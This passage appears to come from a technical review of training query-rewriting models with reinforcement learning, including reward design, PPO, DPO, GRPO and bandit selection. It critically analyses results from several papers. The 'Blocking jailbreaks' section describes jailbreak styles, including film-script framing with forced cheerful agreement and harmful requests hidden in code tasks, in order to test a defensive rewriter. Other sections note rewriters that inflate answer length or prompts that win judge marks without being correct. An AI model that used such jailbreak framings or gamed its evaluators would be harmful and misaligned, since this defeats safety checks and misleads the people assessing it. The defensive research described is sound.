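Dymetman describes a further risk with right-or-wrong rewards. A real network cannot match the ideal distribution exactly, and lowering β then tends to concentrate the network's output on a few successful answers. This loss of variety would matter less for a rewriter, which needs only one good wording per query, than for a model that writes stories. But the same weights handle every query, so a phrase that often earns a reward may spread to queries where it doesn't help. This apparently happened to the rewriter that Li and colleagues trained, which used a stock sentence about a "thorough" author.

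### The Fudan refiner

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University trained a rewriter with a reward model and a safety classifier at once. They wanted better answers to ordinary queries and fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Their rewriter, which they call a refiner, is based on Google's Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

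After the supervised stage on the BPO pairs, they continued with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The training queries were a mixture of ordinary ones from the BPO data and jailbreaks from two public collections. For each answer, the reward was

R(x, y) = 0.5 · R_q(x, y) + 0.5 · R_s(x, y)

R_q is the score from a small reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, and R_s is based on the probability that Meta's LlamaGuard-2 classifier gives to the label "safe". The two parts have equal weights but not equal influence, because R_s can't exceed 1, while average quality scores in the experiments ranged from about 2 to 5.6. On many queries, a modest gain in quality could therefore outweigh a large change in safety.

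The researchers trained one refiner with Vicuna-7B as the target and another with Llama2-7B-Chat, both open models from 2023. They then used the Llama2 refiner, without further training, on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The test queries came from two sets of general instructions, AlpacaEval and DollyEval.

They scored the answers with the reward model used in training and with a larger one, RM-Mistral-7B, that had played no part in it. GPT-4 also compared the answers with and without the refiner. In the table, arrows run from the original queries to the rewrites:

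| Target and test set | Training reward model | Independent reward model | GPT-4 judge, wins minus losses | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AlpacaEval | 1.98 → 2.71 | 3.92 → 4.05 | +13.5 | +55% |
| Vicuna-7B, DollyEval | 2.18 → 2.89 | 3.78 → 3.80 | +30.0 | +97% |
| Llama2-7B, AlpacaEval | 3.04 → 3.52 | 4.26 → 4.31 | +11.5 | +30% |
| Llama2-7B, DollyEval | 2.81 → 3.09 | 3.56 → 3.12 | +18.5 | +52% |
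| GPT-3.5-turbo, AlpacaEval | 2.65 → 3.98 | 5.21 → 6.26 | +35.5 | +50% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, DollyEval | 3.91 → 5.00 | 6.54 → 6.93 | +36.5 | +92% |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval | 5.01 → 5.56 | 8.24 → 8.33 | +12.5 | +28% |
| GPT-4o, DollyEval | 4.73 → 5.47 | 7.19 → 7.35 | +39.5 | +72% |

Reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the improvement measured with GPT-4 as the judge. With the supervised stage alone, wins exceeded losses by at most 7.5 points, and for Llama2 on AlpacaEval, losses slightly exceeded wins. Rewriting added only about 6 to 7 percent to the time needed to generate an answer with the two open target models.

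### Where the two reward models part

The training reward rose in all eight rows, as expected, since training was meant to raise it. The independent reward rose in seven, but most of those gains are smaller than the paper's error margins of about 0.2. Only the gain for GPT-3.5-turbo on AlpacaEval is well above them.

For Llama2 on DollyEval, the training reward rose from 2.81 to 3.09 while the independent model's score fell from 3.56 to 3.12. Wang and colleagues report that the refiner's advantage over the supervised-only version was significant or nearly significant in more than half of their 16 tests. But the nine results they mark this way include that 3.12, which is below the supervised-only version's 3.37.

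GPT-4, also independent of the training, preferred the refiner's answers in this row by 18.5 points. Without human ratings, it is hard to say which evaluator was right. But the answers were 52 percent longer, which may have biased GPT-4's judgment.

The extra length comes from what the refiner adds to the query, as one of the paper's examples shows. A user asks for a list of desirable skills for software engineers to put on LinkedIn. The refiner rewrites the query to request "a comprehensive explanation for each skill", covering its relevance, importance and employability, in a well-structured answer. The new answer still fits the original query, x, because it contains the list, so scoring it against x does not discourage the additions.

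The reward may not be entirely to blame for the fall on DollyEval. When Wang and colleagues used the same data and rewards to train Llama2 directly, changing its weights, the independent model's score on DollyEval rose to 3.91. Putting the refiner in front of this retrained model gave 3.98. A rewriter has fewer ways to raise the score than direct training does, and asking for more detail is one of the easiest. But the refiner did not lower the retrained model's score, so the problem may be specific to its pairing with the original Llama2.

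By GPT-4's judgment, the refiner trained with Llama2 helped both OpenAI models at least as much as it helped Llama2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to preferences the models share because people trained them to give similar kinds of answers. A simpler explanation is that any capable model can act on a request for a fuller, better-organised answer. In either case, the refiner seems to have learned habits that suit chat models and their evaluators in general, more than it learned the peculiarities of Llama2. The researchers expect training directly on a new target model to work better still, but they did not test this with the OpenAI models.

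### Blocking jailbreaks

Averaged over the attack methods, the refiner reduced the jailbreak success rate against all four targets, by about 40 percent for Vicuna, somewhat more than 50 percent for Llama2, and roughly 70 to 75 percent for the two OpenAI models. However, one attack method worked slightly more often against Llama2 with the refiner than without it. With only 50 harmful requests per method, small differences mean little.

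Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording, and rewriting disrupts it. One example in the paper presents a harmful request as a film script and includes an instruction to begin the reply with cheerful agreement. The refiner removes that instruction, leaves the harmful request in plain view, and adds its usual request for a detailed and comprehensive answer. The target model refuses the rewritten prompt.

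The safety reward may have contributed less than the design suggests. For Vicuna, the refiner trained only with supervision, without a safety reward, blocked attacks as well as the one that also had reinforcement learning. For Llama2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, reinforcement learning clearly reduced successful attacks further, mostly for a method that hides harmful requests inside tasks such as completing code.

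For every target, plain paraphrasing, in which GPT-3.5-turbo rewords each prompt, blocked more attacks on average than the refiner did. But it also made ordinary answers worse, lowering the independent reward below that of the original queries on both test sets for all four targets. The refiner lowered it in only one of these eight cases.

Paraphrasing provides some of its safety by losing part of the request. In one of the paper's examples, the paraphrase keeps the instruction to improve a piece of code but leaves out the code, which contained the harmful request. To account for this, Wang and colleagues multiply success in blocking an attack by the similarity between the original prompt and the rewrite. On this combined measure, the refiner averages 0.72, slightly above plain paraphrasing at 0.69.

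All these attacks targeted the models without a refiner in front of them. An attacker who could test prompts against the refiner and the target together might find some that still work after rewriting. The experiments do not measure how often that would happen.

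## How the rewriter learns from the target's answers

A reward is a single number, and a learning algorithm has to turn it into changes to billions of weights in the rewriter, without any gradients from the target. Write J for the average reward and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the rewriter's weights. Then

∇J = E[ A · ∇ ln π(x′ | x) ]

The term ∇ ln π(x′ | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the rewrite x′ more probable. The advantage, A, is the reward for x′ minus the expected reward, and it is the only term that depends on the target's answer. The update makes x′ more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative.

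Algorithms for training rewriters differ mainly in what they compare a reward with: a prediction, a rival rewrite, or the average of a group.

### PPO and a better instruction

PPO, the algorithm behind the Fudan refiner, uses a prediction. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward V(x) that a query will bring, and the advantage is A = R − V(x), as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains. PPO then maximises

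E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ],  with ρ = π(x′ | x) / π_old(x′ | x)

π_old is the rewriter as it was when it produced x′, so ρ measures how much more probable x′ has become since then. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a successful rewrite earns no further credit once it is 20 percent more probable than before, which limits how far one lucky answer can move the weights in a single step.

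Kong and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to train PRewrite, their task-level system. The rewriter and the target were both PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and the target's weights stayed fixed. The rewriter started from a plain instruction for each task and learned a better one:

| Task | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Change to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 29.9 | 52.0 | The bare word "SOLUTION" became "Provide a detailed solution to the problem." |
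| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 24.1 | 29.3 | "Answer the question" became a request for at most 15 words, with an example |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.9 | 84.5 | Much the same request, without numbers in front of the four labels |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 96.3 | 96.5 | Two sentences of explanation became "sentiment classification" |

The gain on SST-2 is about two reviews out of 871. The target could already do the task, and two words were enough to request it.

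On arithmetic, the new instruction probably led the target to write out its working. Kong and colleagues give a similar explanation for the instruction they learned for the larger PaLM 2-L, which refers to "the steps in the SOLUTION" and raised accuracy from 37.0 to 83.8 percent. The exact wording seems to matter little. They also sampled ten instructions for PaLM 2-S and kept the one that did best on held-out problems. That instruction asked for a "clear and concise" solution instead of a detailed one, and scored 53.6.

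Much of this gain came from starting with a prompt that worked poorly for models of that time. Savolainen and colleagues started with the same bare "SOLUTION" but used a newer open model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the target. That model solved 82.38 percent of problems with the bare word and 83.60 percent with their best learned instruction. Newer models usually write out the steps of an arithmetic problem unprompted, so the instruction could add little.

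The gain on factual questions may come partly from the scoring. Kong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a target that replied with a correct full sentence instead of just "Joe Biden" would get no credit. Asking for short answers avoids this problem without improving the target's knowledge.

Methods without reinforcement learning also found such instructions. Three of them have a model propose instructions and then keep the ones that test well. On arithmetic with PaLM 2-L, they scored between 77.9 and 83.9 percent.

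### PPO on single queries, and where it breaks down

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Instructed Derived Prompt Generation Meets In-Context Learning*, trained a per-query rewriter with the KL-penalised objective usually used with PPO. They skipped the supervised stage and instead instructed Llama-3-8B to write a fuller and more answerable version of each question. GPT-4o was the target, and GPT-4 compared its answers to the rewrites with its answers to the original queries on the 80 questions of Vicuna Eval. The rewrites' wins exceeded their losses by 17.6 points with the untrained rewriter, 53.8 with supervised training and 67.6 with reinforcement learning.

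Their reward scores the answer against the rewrite x′, so it does not penalize a rewrite that changes the question. They recognized this risk and added a safeguard. The target first answers the rewrite, then receives that question and answer as an example to imitate while it answers the user's original query. This raised the margin to 86.2 points but required a second call to the target. Even the untrained rewriter reached 39.1 points this way.

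One of their examples suggests that some of the gain comes from the rewriter outlining the answer. A user asks about the health benefits of green tea, and the rewrite lists ten, including heart and liver health. The target's answer then goes through the list. The original query had produced an answer with six benefits, so the judge had good reason to prefer the longer one.

PPO can evidently train a rewriter, but it is easy to set up badly and can fail outright. Savolainen and colleagues tried three PPO settings on Natural Questions, running each only once and attaching a small critic to the rewriter instead of using a separate critic model. The target scored 56.3 percent with the original instruction and 52.1, 35.9 and 4.0 percent with the learned ones. In some runs the reward never rose, and in others the rewriter produced repeated symbols and nonsense. Kong and colleagues, by contrast,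 got consistent results from five runs of PRewrite.

### Learning from pairs of rewrites

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a critic nor a reward score during training. It follows from the optimum in the previous section, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x′) = β · ln[ π*(x′ | x) / π_ref(x′ | x) ] + β · ln Z

Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible rewrite. But it is the same for all rewrites of one query, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one rewrite from that of another. DPO assumes that a better rewrite x₊ beats a worse one x₋ with probability σ(r(x₊) − r(x₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It then adjusts the rewriter to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, by minimising

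L = −E[ ln σ( β · ln[ π(x₊ | x) / π_ref(x₊ | x) ] − β · ln[ π(x₋ | x) / π_ref(x₋ | x) ] ) ]

Before training, both ratios equal 1, σ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better rewrite and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 0.1 the difference is 0.1 · ln 4, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

Chen and colleagues trained their question rewriter this way, but used the average probability of a rewrite's tokens instead of the probability of the whole rewrite. For each training question, an untrained Llama-3-8B wrote 100 different rewrites, and a fixed copy of the same model answered the original question and every rewrite. A rewrite counted as better than the original if its answer scored at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. It counted as worse if its answer scored no higher on any measure and lower on at least one. The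 researchers discarded rewrites with mixed results.

They paired the highest-scoring better rewrites with worse ones drawn at random. For K-QA, a set of medical questions from real patients, they took up to 10 better and 20 worse rewrites per question. That gave at most 200 pairs for each of 101 questions, or about 20,000 in all.

The target answers everything before training begins, so the method uses few resources and is stable. But the target never answers the new kinds of rewrite that the rewriter produces as training changes it. The loss also ignores how much better one rewrite is than another, so a rewrite that adds one required fact to the answer counts as much as one that adds five.

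### What the question rewriter gained

Chen and colleagues tested the trained rewriters with Llama-3-8B, the target used in training, and with five other targets, including GPT-4o. Their third dataset, OASST1QA, consists of general questions, and a reward model estimates how likely people are to prefer each answer.

| Measure | Test questions | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-QA, share of required facts covered | 50 | 0.457 → 0.460 | 0.517 → 0.625 |
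| K-QA, contradicted facts per question | 50 | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.28 → 0.24 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 205 | 0.740 → 0.779 | 0.863 → 0.864 |
| OASST1QA, predicted preference | 93 | 0.865 → 0.910 | 0.853 → 0.910 |

The most striking result is that GPT-4o's answers on K-QA became more complete, while those of Llama-3-8B, the model the rewriter trained with, barely improved. GPT-4o may have known more of the required facts, so a better question led it to include more of them. On TruthfulQA the pattern reversed, with a clear gain for Llama-3-8B and a negligible one for GPT-4o.

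The K-QA figures call for some caution because Llama-3-8B, which judged whether each answer contained each required fact, was right only about 70 percent of the time. Selecting the top 10 of 100 rewrites by its scores also tends to favor rewrites it scored too high. Chen and colleagues tried three other ways of choosing the pairs, which gave GPT-4o scores between 0.538 and 0.576 on the same 50 questions. All four results beat the original 0.517, so some improvement is likely, but 0.625 is the highest of the four.

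Pairing the best rewrites with the worst ones left answers on K-QA less complete than answers to the original questions for three of the six targets. This was probably because the worst rewrites were so poor that the rewriter learned little from telling them apart from the best.

More pairs did not always help. On K-QA, performance held up between roughly 5,000 and 20,000 pairs, then completeness fell and contradictions rose sharply. On OASST1QA, scores climbed up to 20,000 pairs and then declined. Chen and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, which is plausible, since the extra pairs came from the same questions. The decline on K-QA may also be due to weaker examples of good rewriting, because they went from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs by taking the 20 best rewrites of each question instead of the 10 best.

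Rewriters trained on one dataset carried over poorly to the others. With Llama-3-8B answering, the rewriter trained on OASST1QA lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.740 to 0.716. The one trained on TruthfulQA cut contradictions on K-QA from 0.44 to 0.28 but also lowered completeness from 0.457 to 0.410. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on several measures at once produces more general rewriters, because the K-QA and TruthfulQA rewriters both helped on OASST1QA, but three rewriters are limited evidence for this.

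To find what good rewrites had in common, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the 50 K-QA test questions and their rewrites on ten qualities, such as politeness and clarity, then used a statistical model to predict the answer scores from the ratings. Questions with a more professional tone tended to get more complete answers, while shorter questions and those that did not hint at an answer tended to get answers with fewer contradictions. One rewrite changed "How do I know if it's a canker sore versus herpes?" to a question about how to distinguish the two by "their symptoms and characteristics". The answer then covered three of six required facts instead of two, and no longer contradicted any.

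The ratings explained a little over half of the variation in the scores, but Chen and colleagues fitted and checked the model on the same 100 questions, which makes the fit look better than it is. Still, the preference for brevity contrasts with BPO and the Fudan refiner, which learned to ask for more. Unlike the scores behind those two, K-QA also counts contradictions, and longer answers have more chances to include one.

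### Comparing a group of rewrites

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a simple average. The rewriter produces G rewrites of the same query, the target answers each of them, and the advantage of rewrite i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rest is PPO's clipped objective, usually with a KL penalty. When Savolainen and colleagues swapped PPO for GRPO, the target's accuracy on Natural Questions was 59.2 percent, compared with 52.1 for the best PPO setting. On GSM8K it was 83.6 against 78.4. A supervised stage before GRPO made their results worse (55.5 and 70.5 percent), which is further evidence that a warm start is optional for models that can already follow a rewriting instruction.

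Qi and colleagues used GRPO to train their multilingual rewriter, mRewriter-R1. It works in three turns, which deal with language, structure and meaning. In each turn, it chooses an operation from a short list and applies it. For example, it can translate only the key terms, group the facts by person, restate the problem as a calculation or leave the question unchanged.

One Chinese problem in the paper concerns a mother, Emily, and her four children. The first turn translated the problem but gave the daughter, Amy, her mother's name. The second turn put the age relations in a list. The third was useful here because it corrected the first turn's mistake by changing the duplicate name back to "Amy".

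Qi and colleagues also retrained the rewriter with parts of the menu removed and repeated the test on school arithmetic in eleven languages:

| Operations allowed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Language, structure and meaning | 73.9 |
| Language only | 71.7 |
| Structure only | 71.1 |
| Meaning only | 70.4 |
| Free rewriting without a menu | 64.9 |
| No rewriting | 65.2 |

Without the menu, training collapsed and the rewriter became useless. Qi and colleagues explain that many different texts can express the same rewriting idea, so the reward for a good idea is spread thinly across them. A menu, they say, lets the algorithm credit the idea directly. But a menu isn't always necessary, since Lyu and colleagues trained their translation rewriter without one. It may matter more for three-turn rewriting judged by a single right-or-wrong score.

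The menu did not prevent the rewriter from making some right answers wrong. Over 2,750 test questions, mRewriter-R1 turned 402 wrong answers into right ones and 110 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain of 292 is 10.6 percent of the questions, more than the 8.7 points between the headline scores, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. About 11 percent of the rewrites lost at least one number from the original problem. Some losses are harmless, such as a number written out as a word, but others could easily spoil an arithmetic problem.

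### Why English improved too

Accuracy on the English questions rose from 87.2 to 92.8 percent, although they needed no translation. Reorganising the problems and replacing pronouns may have helped. The rewriter also sometimes solved part of the problem itself. In another of the paper's examples, it turned a problem about two people's weights into three lines of algebra that needed only the numbers filled in.

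A third possibility, which has little to do with understanding, is that the rewriter gained points merely by drawing shorter answers. The target wrote an average of 507 tokens for the original questions and 218 for the rewrites. With two of the competing methods the average was exactly 512.00, which is hard to explain unless every answer ran into a limit of 512 tokens. The paper does not state a limit, but if there was one, it may have cut off some answers to the original questions before they reached the result.

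Two other results fit this explanation. Language, structure and meaning operations each gained more than five points when used alone, as expected if they shared some effect such as shortening the answers. Qi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a target that tends to reason at length. It solved 34.0 percent of the English problems as written and 87.6 percent after they were "translated" into English. Clearer wording is unlikely to explain such a large gain, since the problems were already in English.

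The evidence is indirect, and a model can also keep generating until it reaches the token limit after giving a correct answer. Repeating the test with a limit of several thousand tokens would show how much of the gain remains.

### When a group teaches nothing

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Suppose the rewriter produces eight rewrites of a question and each earns 1 or 0. The formula then gives these advantages:

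| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight succeed, the mean reward is 1 and every reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so in practice programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. If all eight fail, every advantage is again 0. In both cases, the target has generated eight answers, but the rewriter learns nothing from the rewards about which wording works better.

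When a question is easy or hard for the target, its eight answers are often all right or all wrong. If the target has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly whatever the rewrite, all eight answers will be right about 66 percent of the time. If the chance is 5 percent, all eight will be wrong just as often. At 50 percent, the answers will be all right or all wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from questions of medium difficulty.

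The other algorithms have the same problem. DPO gets no preference pairs from a question whose rewrites all score the same. With PPO, eight successes can still produce positive advantages if the critic predicted a lower reward, but these raise the probability of all eight rewrites alike.

Formatting errors can also produce groups in which every output earns the same reward. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, any output in the wrong format earns zero, and the supervised stage is meant to prevent this uniformity.

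Finer-grained rewards help because they can score two wrong answers differently. On Natural Questions, Kong and colleagues replaced the exact-match reward with F1, which gives partial credit for the words an answer shares with the reference. The final score, still measured by exact matching, rose from 29.3 to 30.6 percent. Adding a measure of the probability the target assigned to the correct answer raised it to 32.3 percent, although using that measure alone lowered it to 12.7 percent. The measure also requires access to the target's probabilities, which a strict black box doesn't provide.

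Savolainen and colleagues used the judges' marks for prompt quality as an extra signal. Without those marks, the rewriter barely changed its instructions. With them, it did change the instructions, and accuracy was 2.0 points higher on Natural Questions and 0.8 points higher on GSM8K. They warn that much of the rise in reward may come from prompts that earn high marks from the judges rather than from correct answers. The differences are also small for single runs. On Natural Questions, even the almost unchanged instruction scored 57.2 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for the original.

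### Luck in the target's answers

The rewriter may still learn the wrong lesson from a group with mixed results. Suppose a target has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem however it is worded. On average, one rewrite in eight will succeed by luck, and the table above shows that this rewrite then gets the strongest possible reinforcement.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out how much of the variation between scores is luck. They studied task-level instructions, but for a single question the same formula applies to rewrites. Take N rewrites, let the target answer each one M times, and write pₙ for the true success rate of rewrite n and p̄ for the average of these rates. The expected variance of the measured scores is

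(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term comes from chance in the answers and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from real differences between the rewrites.

Suppose two rewrites have true success rates of 60 and 70 percent, which is a useful difference. With one answer to each, the first term, which comes from chance, is 0.25 · (0.24 + 0.21), or 0.1125, and the second, which comes from the real difference, is 0.0025. Chance therefore contributes 45 times as much, and the two terms would be equal only with 45 answers to each rewrite. With one answer each, the results will differ 46 percent of the time, and the worse rewrite will win in about two-fifths of those cases.

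Kong and colleagues set the target to always give its most probable answer, which makes the reward repeatable. But a tiny change in wording can still flip the answer, so a rewrite may succeed because of a coincidence that won't recur with the next question. Savolainen and colleagues noticed during training that an unsuitable prompt sometimes got a correct answer and a careful one did not.

Gao and colleagues trained a model to write instructions for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The reward rose steadily on a test of following precise instructions but stayed flat on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Real differences between instructions on AIME were small compared with random variation, and averaging over 30 problems shrank them further, because an instruction that helped with one problem often hurt with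 another.

They then trained on only two of the 30 problems, the two where the choice of instruction made the most difference. Accuracy on the following year's competition rose from 47.03 to 54.01 percent, while training on all 30 had given 47.24. The learned instruction was to think aloud and include doubts and dead ends, so here too the gain probably came from the model writing out more of its working. Results depended heavily on which problems were used, as a second pair gave 50.10 percent and a single problem gave 44.95. With a smaller target model, the best pair gained little more than a point. On the instruction-following test, training on fewer examples made the results worse.

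A per-query rewriter avoids some of this because it compares rewrites of one question at a time, so each wording has to suit only that question rather than thirty. But a limited number of answers has to cover thousands of questions, so each rewrite is judged on only a few answers, and the result depends mostly on chance.

One remedy is to test the rewriter's instructions regularly on held-out examples during training and keep the best one found at any point. Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025) did this in *PRL*, using a task-level rewriter trained with GRPO. On seven text classification tasks, the kept instructions averaged 82.14 percent, compared with 81.14 for the strongest competing method and 78.31 for the better of two sets of human-written instructions. Instructions taken only from the end of training averaged 79.50, lower than several competitors, so the lead depended on the repeated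 testing.

The margin was larger on a set of harder mathematics problems, where PRL scored 44.40 percent and the next best method scored 40.13. On GSM8K, PRL came a close second. During training, the rewriter began to invent short worked examples, such as film reviews with the correct label. The reward did not require examples, but they evidently helped the target.

Savolainen and colleagues had less success when they let the trained rewriter choose among its own instructions without testing them. The choice sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In one run on news summaries, the rewriter's most probable instruction was to tell a family-friendly joke, and the target replied to every article with jokes. Testing the instruction on a few articles would have caught this, but per-query rewriting seldom allows such a test.

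## Choosing whether and how to rewrite each query

Most of the rewriters so far reword every query they receive. This can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and average accuracy can hide the losses. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tested task-level prompts, found that at least 13 results changed on a 49-question legal test, although the total number of correct answers changed by only one. A more careful system would decide for each query whether to rewrite it, and how.

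### When rewriting everything does harm

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) measured how rewriting queries affects search results. A small model, Ministral 8B, reworded each query under a typical instruction to keep the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context. A search program then ranked documents by how closely their meaning matched the query's. Kotte scored each ranking by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the top ten results.

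Averaged over four versions of the search program, rewriting lowered the score on FiQA, a set of 648 financial questions, by a relative 9.0 percent. With one version, the score fell from 0.500 to 0.448. This loss is well established, and it persisted when GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting. On TREC-COVID, a set of 50 queries about the pandemic, rewriting raised the average score by a relative 5.1 percent, but with so few queries the gain could be chance. Rewriting made almost no difference on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

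Some of the worst failures came from tiny changes. One query was "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (a US retirement account), and the rewriter replaced "transfer" with "rollover". The relevant document used only "transfer", and the query's score dropped from 1 to 0. Another query was about how "taking over payments" works in personal finance, but the rewriter added "in e-commerce platforms". But on TREC-COVID, one query's score rose from 0.32 to 0.87 when the early name "2019-nCOV" was replaced with "COVID-19", the name most of the documents used.

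Kotte concludes that rewriting helps when it moves a query towards the documents' vocabulary and hurts when it moves it away. The examples fit this, but the statistics are less convincing. In the TREC-COVID queries that improved, the new words were on average 1,153 times as common in the documents as the words they replaced, compared with 2.7 times in the queries that got worse. A few extreme cases produce the first average, and the medians are much closer, at 2.54 and 1.99.

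A chat model would probably handle "rollover" as well as "transfer", so lost vocabulary matters less when the target is a language model. An invented detail about e-commerce could mislead either kind of target. A cautious instruction reduces the harm somewhat. When Kotte told the rewriter to preserve every technical term and add no constraints, the share of FiQA queries it harmed fell from 35.3 to 23.6 percent. An instruction that let it expand freely raised the share to 42.4 percent.

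### QueryBandits: five kinds of rewrite

Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, gave the choice of rewrite to a learning algorithm. Their system, QueryBandits, comes from JPMorgan's AI research group and handles each query in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answers 17 yes-or-no questions about the query, such as whether it contains a negation, a superlative, a rare word or a vague pronoun, and whether it needs specialist knowledge. The answers form a list f of ones and zeros.
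2. The learner looks at f and picks one of five kinds of rewrite: paraphrase, simplify, disambiguate (replace vague references), expand (spell out implied context) or clarify terms (add short definitions).
3. GPT-4o carries out the rewrite, using a fixed prompt for that kind.
4. The target, an earlier version of GPT-4o, answers the rewritten query.
5. A scorer compares the answer with a reference answer, and the learner updates its estimates.

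Only the second step involves learning. The learner keeps 17 weights for each kind of rewrite, 85 in all, and a measure of their uncertainty. The rewriters in earlier sections have billions of weights.

In the paper's main example, GPT-4o counted eight integers between 6 and 74/5. The learner chose to expand the question, the rewrite stated the bounds explicitly, and GPT-4o then counted nine. The correct count is nine if 6 is included and eight if it isn't, so the rewrite helped by resolving the ambiguity to match the reference answer.

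The reward combines three scores:

R = 0.6 · J + 0.3 · F + 0.1 · B

J is 1 if a GPT-4o judge marks the answer correct and 0 if not. F measures how similar the answer's text is to the reference, allowing for small differences, and B is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference. A correct answer worded differently from the reference might have J = 1, F = 0.5 and B = 0.4, for a reward of 0.79. A wrong answer that resembles the reference might have J = 0, F = 0.8 and B = 0.7, for a reward of 0.31.

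Cho and colleagues added the two text scores because the judge's verdict alone gives no credit for near misses. They checked the formula on 1,000 human-labelled answers, and a correct answer outscored a wrong one about 97 percent of the time. But the formula needs a reference answer, so the system can't keep learning from ordinary users' questions, which don't have one.

### How Thompson sampling makes the choice

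In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and sees only what the chosen machine pays. QueryBandits likewise gets a reward only for the rewrite it picks, not for the other four it could have picked. If it always picks the kind of rewrite that has done best so far, it may stick with one that scored well early by chance, but if it keeps trying all five equally, it makes little use of the rewards it has already received.

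Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, experiments more when there is more doubt about the options. The learner holds a belief about each option, with a best estimate and a spread around it. It draws one random value from each belief and picks the option with the highest draw.

Suppose the learner estimates a reward of 0.70 for expanding a query, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It has rarely tried simplifying, so its estimate of 0.65 for that option has a larger standard deviation of 0.15. Simplifying gets the higher draw about 38 percent of the time, so the learner tries it often. If more experience leaves both estimates unchanged but shrinks both standard deviations to 0.02, simplifying gets the higher draw only about 4 percent of the time.

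In QueryBandits the beliefs are about the weights of the 17 features. For each kind of rewrite a, the learner draws a set of weights from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μₐ and covariance Σₐ:

θₐ ~ N(μₐ, Σₐ)

It then picks the kind with the largest f · θₐ, which is the sum of the drawn weights for the features that the query has. After seeing the reward R, it updates its beliefs about that kind only:

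Σ′ₐ⁻¹ = Σₐ⁻¹ + f fᵀ / σ²

μ′ₐ = Σ′ₐ ( Σₐ⁻¹ μₐ + R f / σ² )

The primes mark the new values, and σ² is the assumed variance of the noise in a single reward. With only one feature, the second line is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new reward. For example, if the old estimate is 0.50, its variance and σ² are both 0.04, and the reward is 1, then the new estimate is 0.75 with a variance of 0.02.

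### What the fixed rules and the learners scored

Cho and colleagues ran the system on 16 tests drawn from 13 sets of questions, with about 1,050 questions in each test. They compared it with no rewriting, with five fixed rewriting rules and with other bandit algorithms, some of which ignored the features:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.681 |
| Always paraphrase | 0.682 |
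| Always simplify | 0.682 |
| Always disambiguate | 0.661 |
| Always clarify terms | 0.658 |
| Always expand | 0.619 |
| Thompson sampling without the features | 0.722 |
| Thompson sampling with the features | 0.766 |

Of the five fixed rules, paraphrasing and simplifying worked as well as leaving queries unchanged, and the other three did worse. Only the prompts for those three include an instruction to insert a bracketed placeholder, such as "[timeframe]", wherever a needed detail is missing. A question with a blank in it may read as unfinished, so the poor results could be due more to these prompts than to expanding or clarifying in general.

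There is a problem with the figures, although the learners' scores look much better and Cho and colleagues present the 0.766 as an accuracy 8.5 points above the baseline.

### A gain that should not be possible

A learner that ignores the features can only choose some kinds of rewrite more often than others. Its average score is therefore a weighted average of the five fixed rules' scores, so apart from luck it can't beat the best of them. The best rule varies between tests, but even picking the best one for every test gives an average of only 0.689. Yet Thompson sampling without the features scored 0.722, and two other algorithms that ignored them scored 0.740 and 0.756.

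Repeated questions can't account for this, because Cho and colleagues mention resampling questions for only one dataset, TruthfulQA, and a learner without the features couldn't recognise a question it had seen before. They don't give a cause, but a table in their appendix suggests one.

The table lists each method's regret, the gap between the reward it earned and the best reward any available rewrite would have earned. Average reward plus average regret should therefore be the same for every method, and this sum can't exceed 1. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the sum is 0.91 for no rewriting and for all five fixed rules, but it is as high as 1.009 among the learners.

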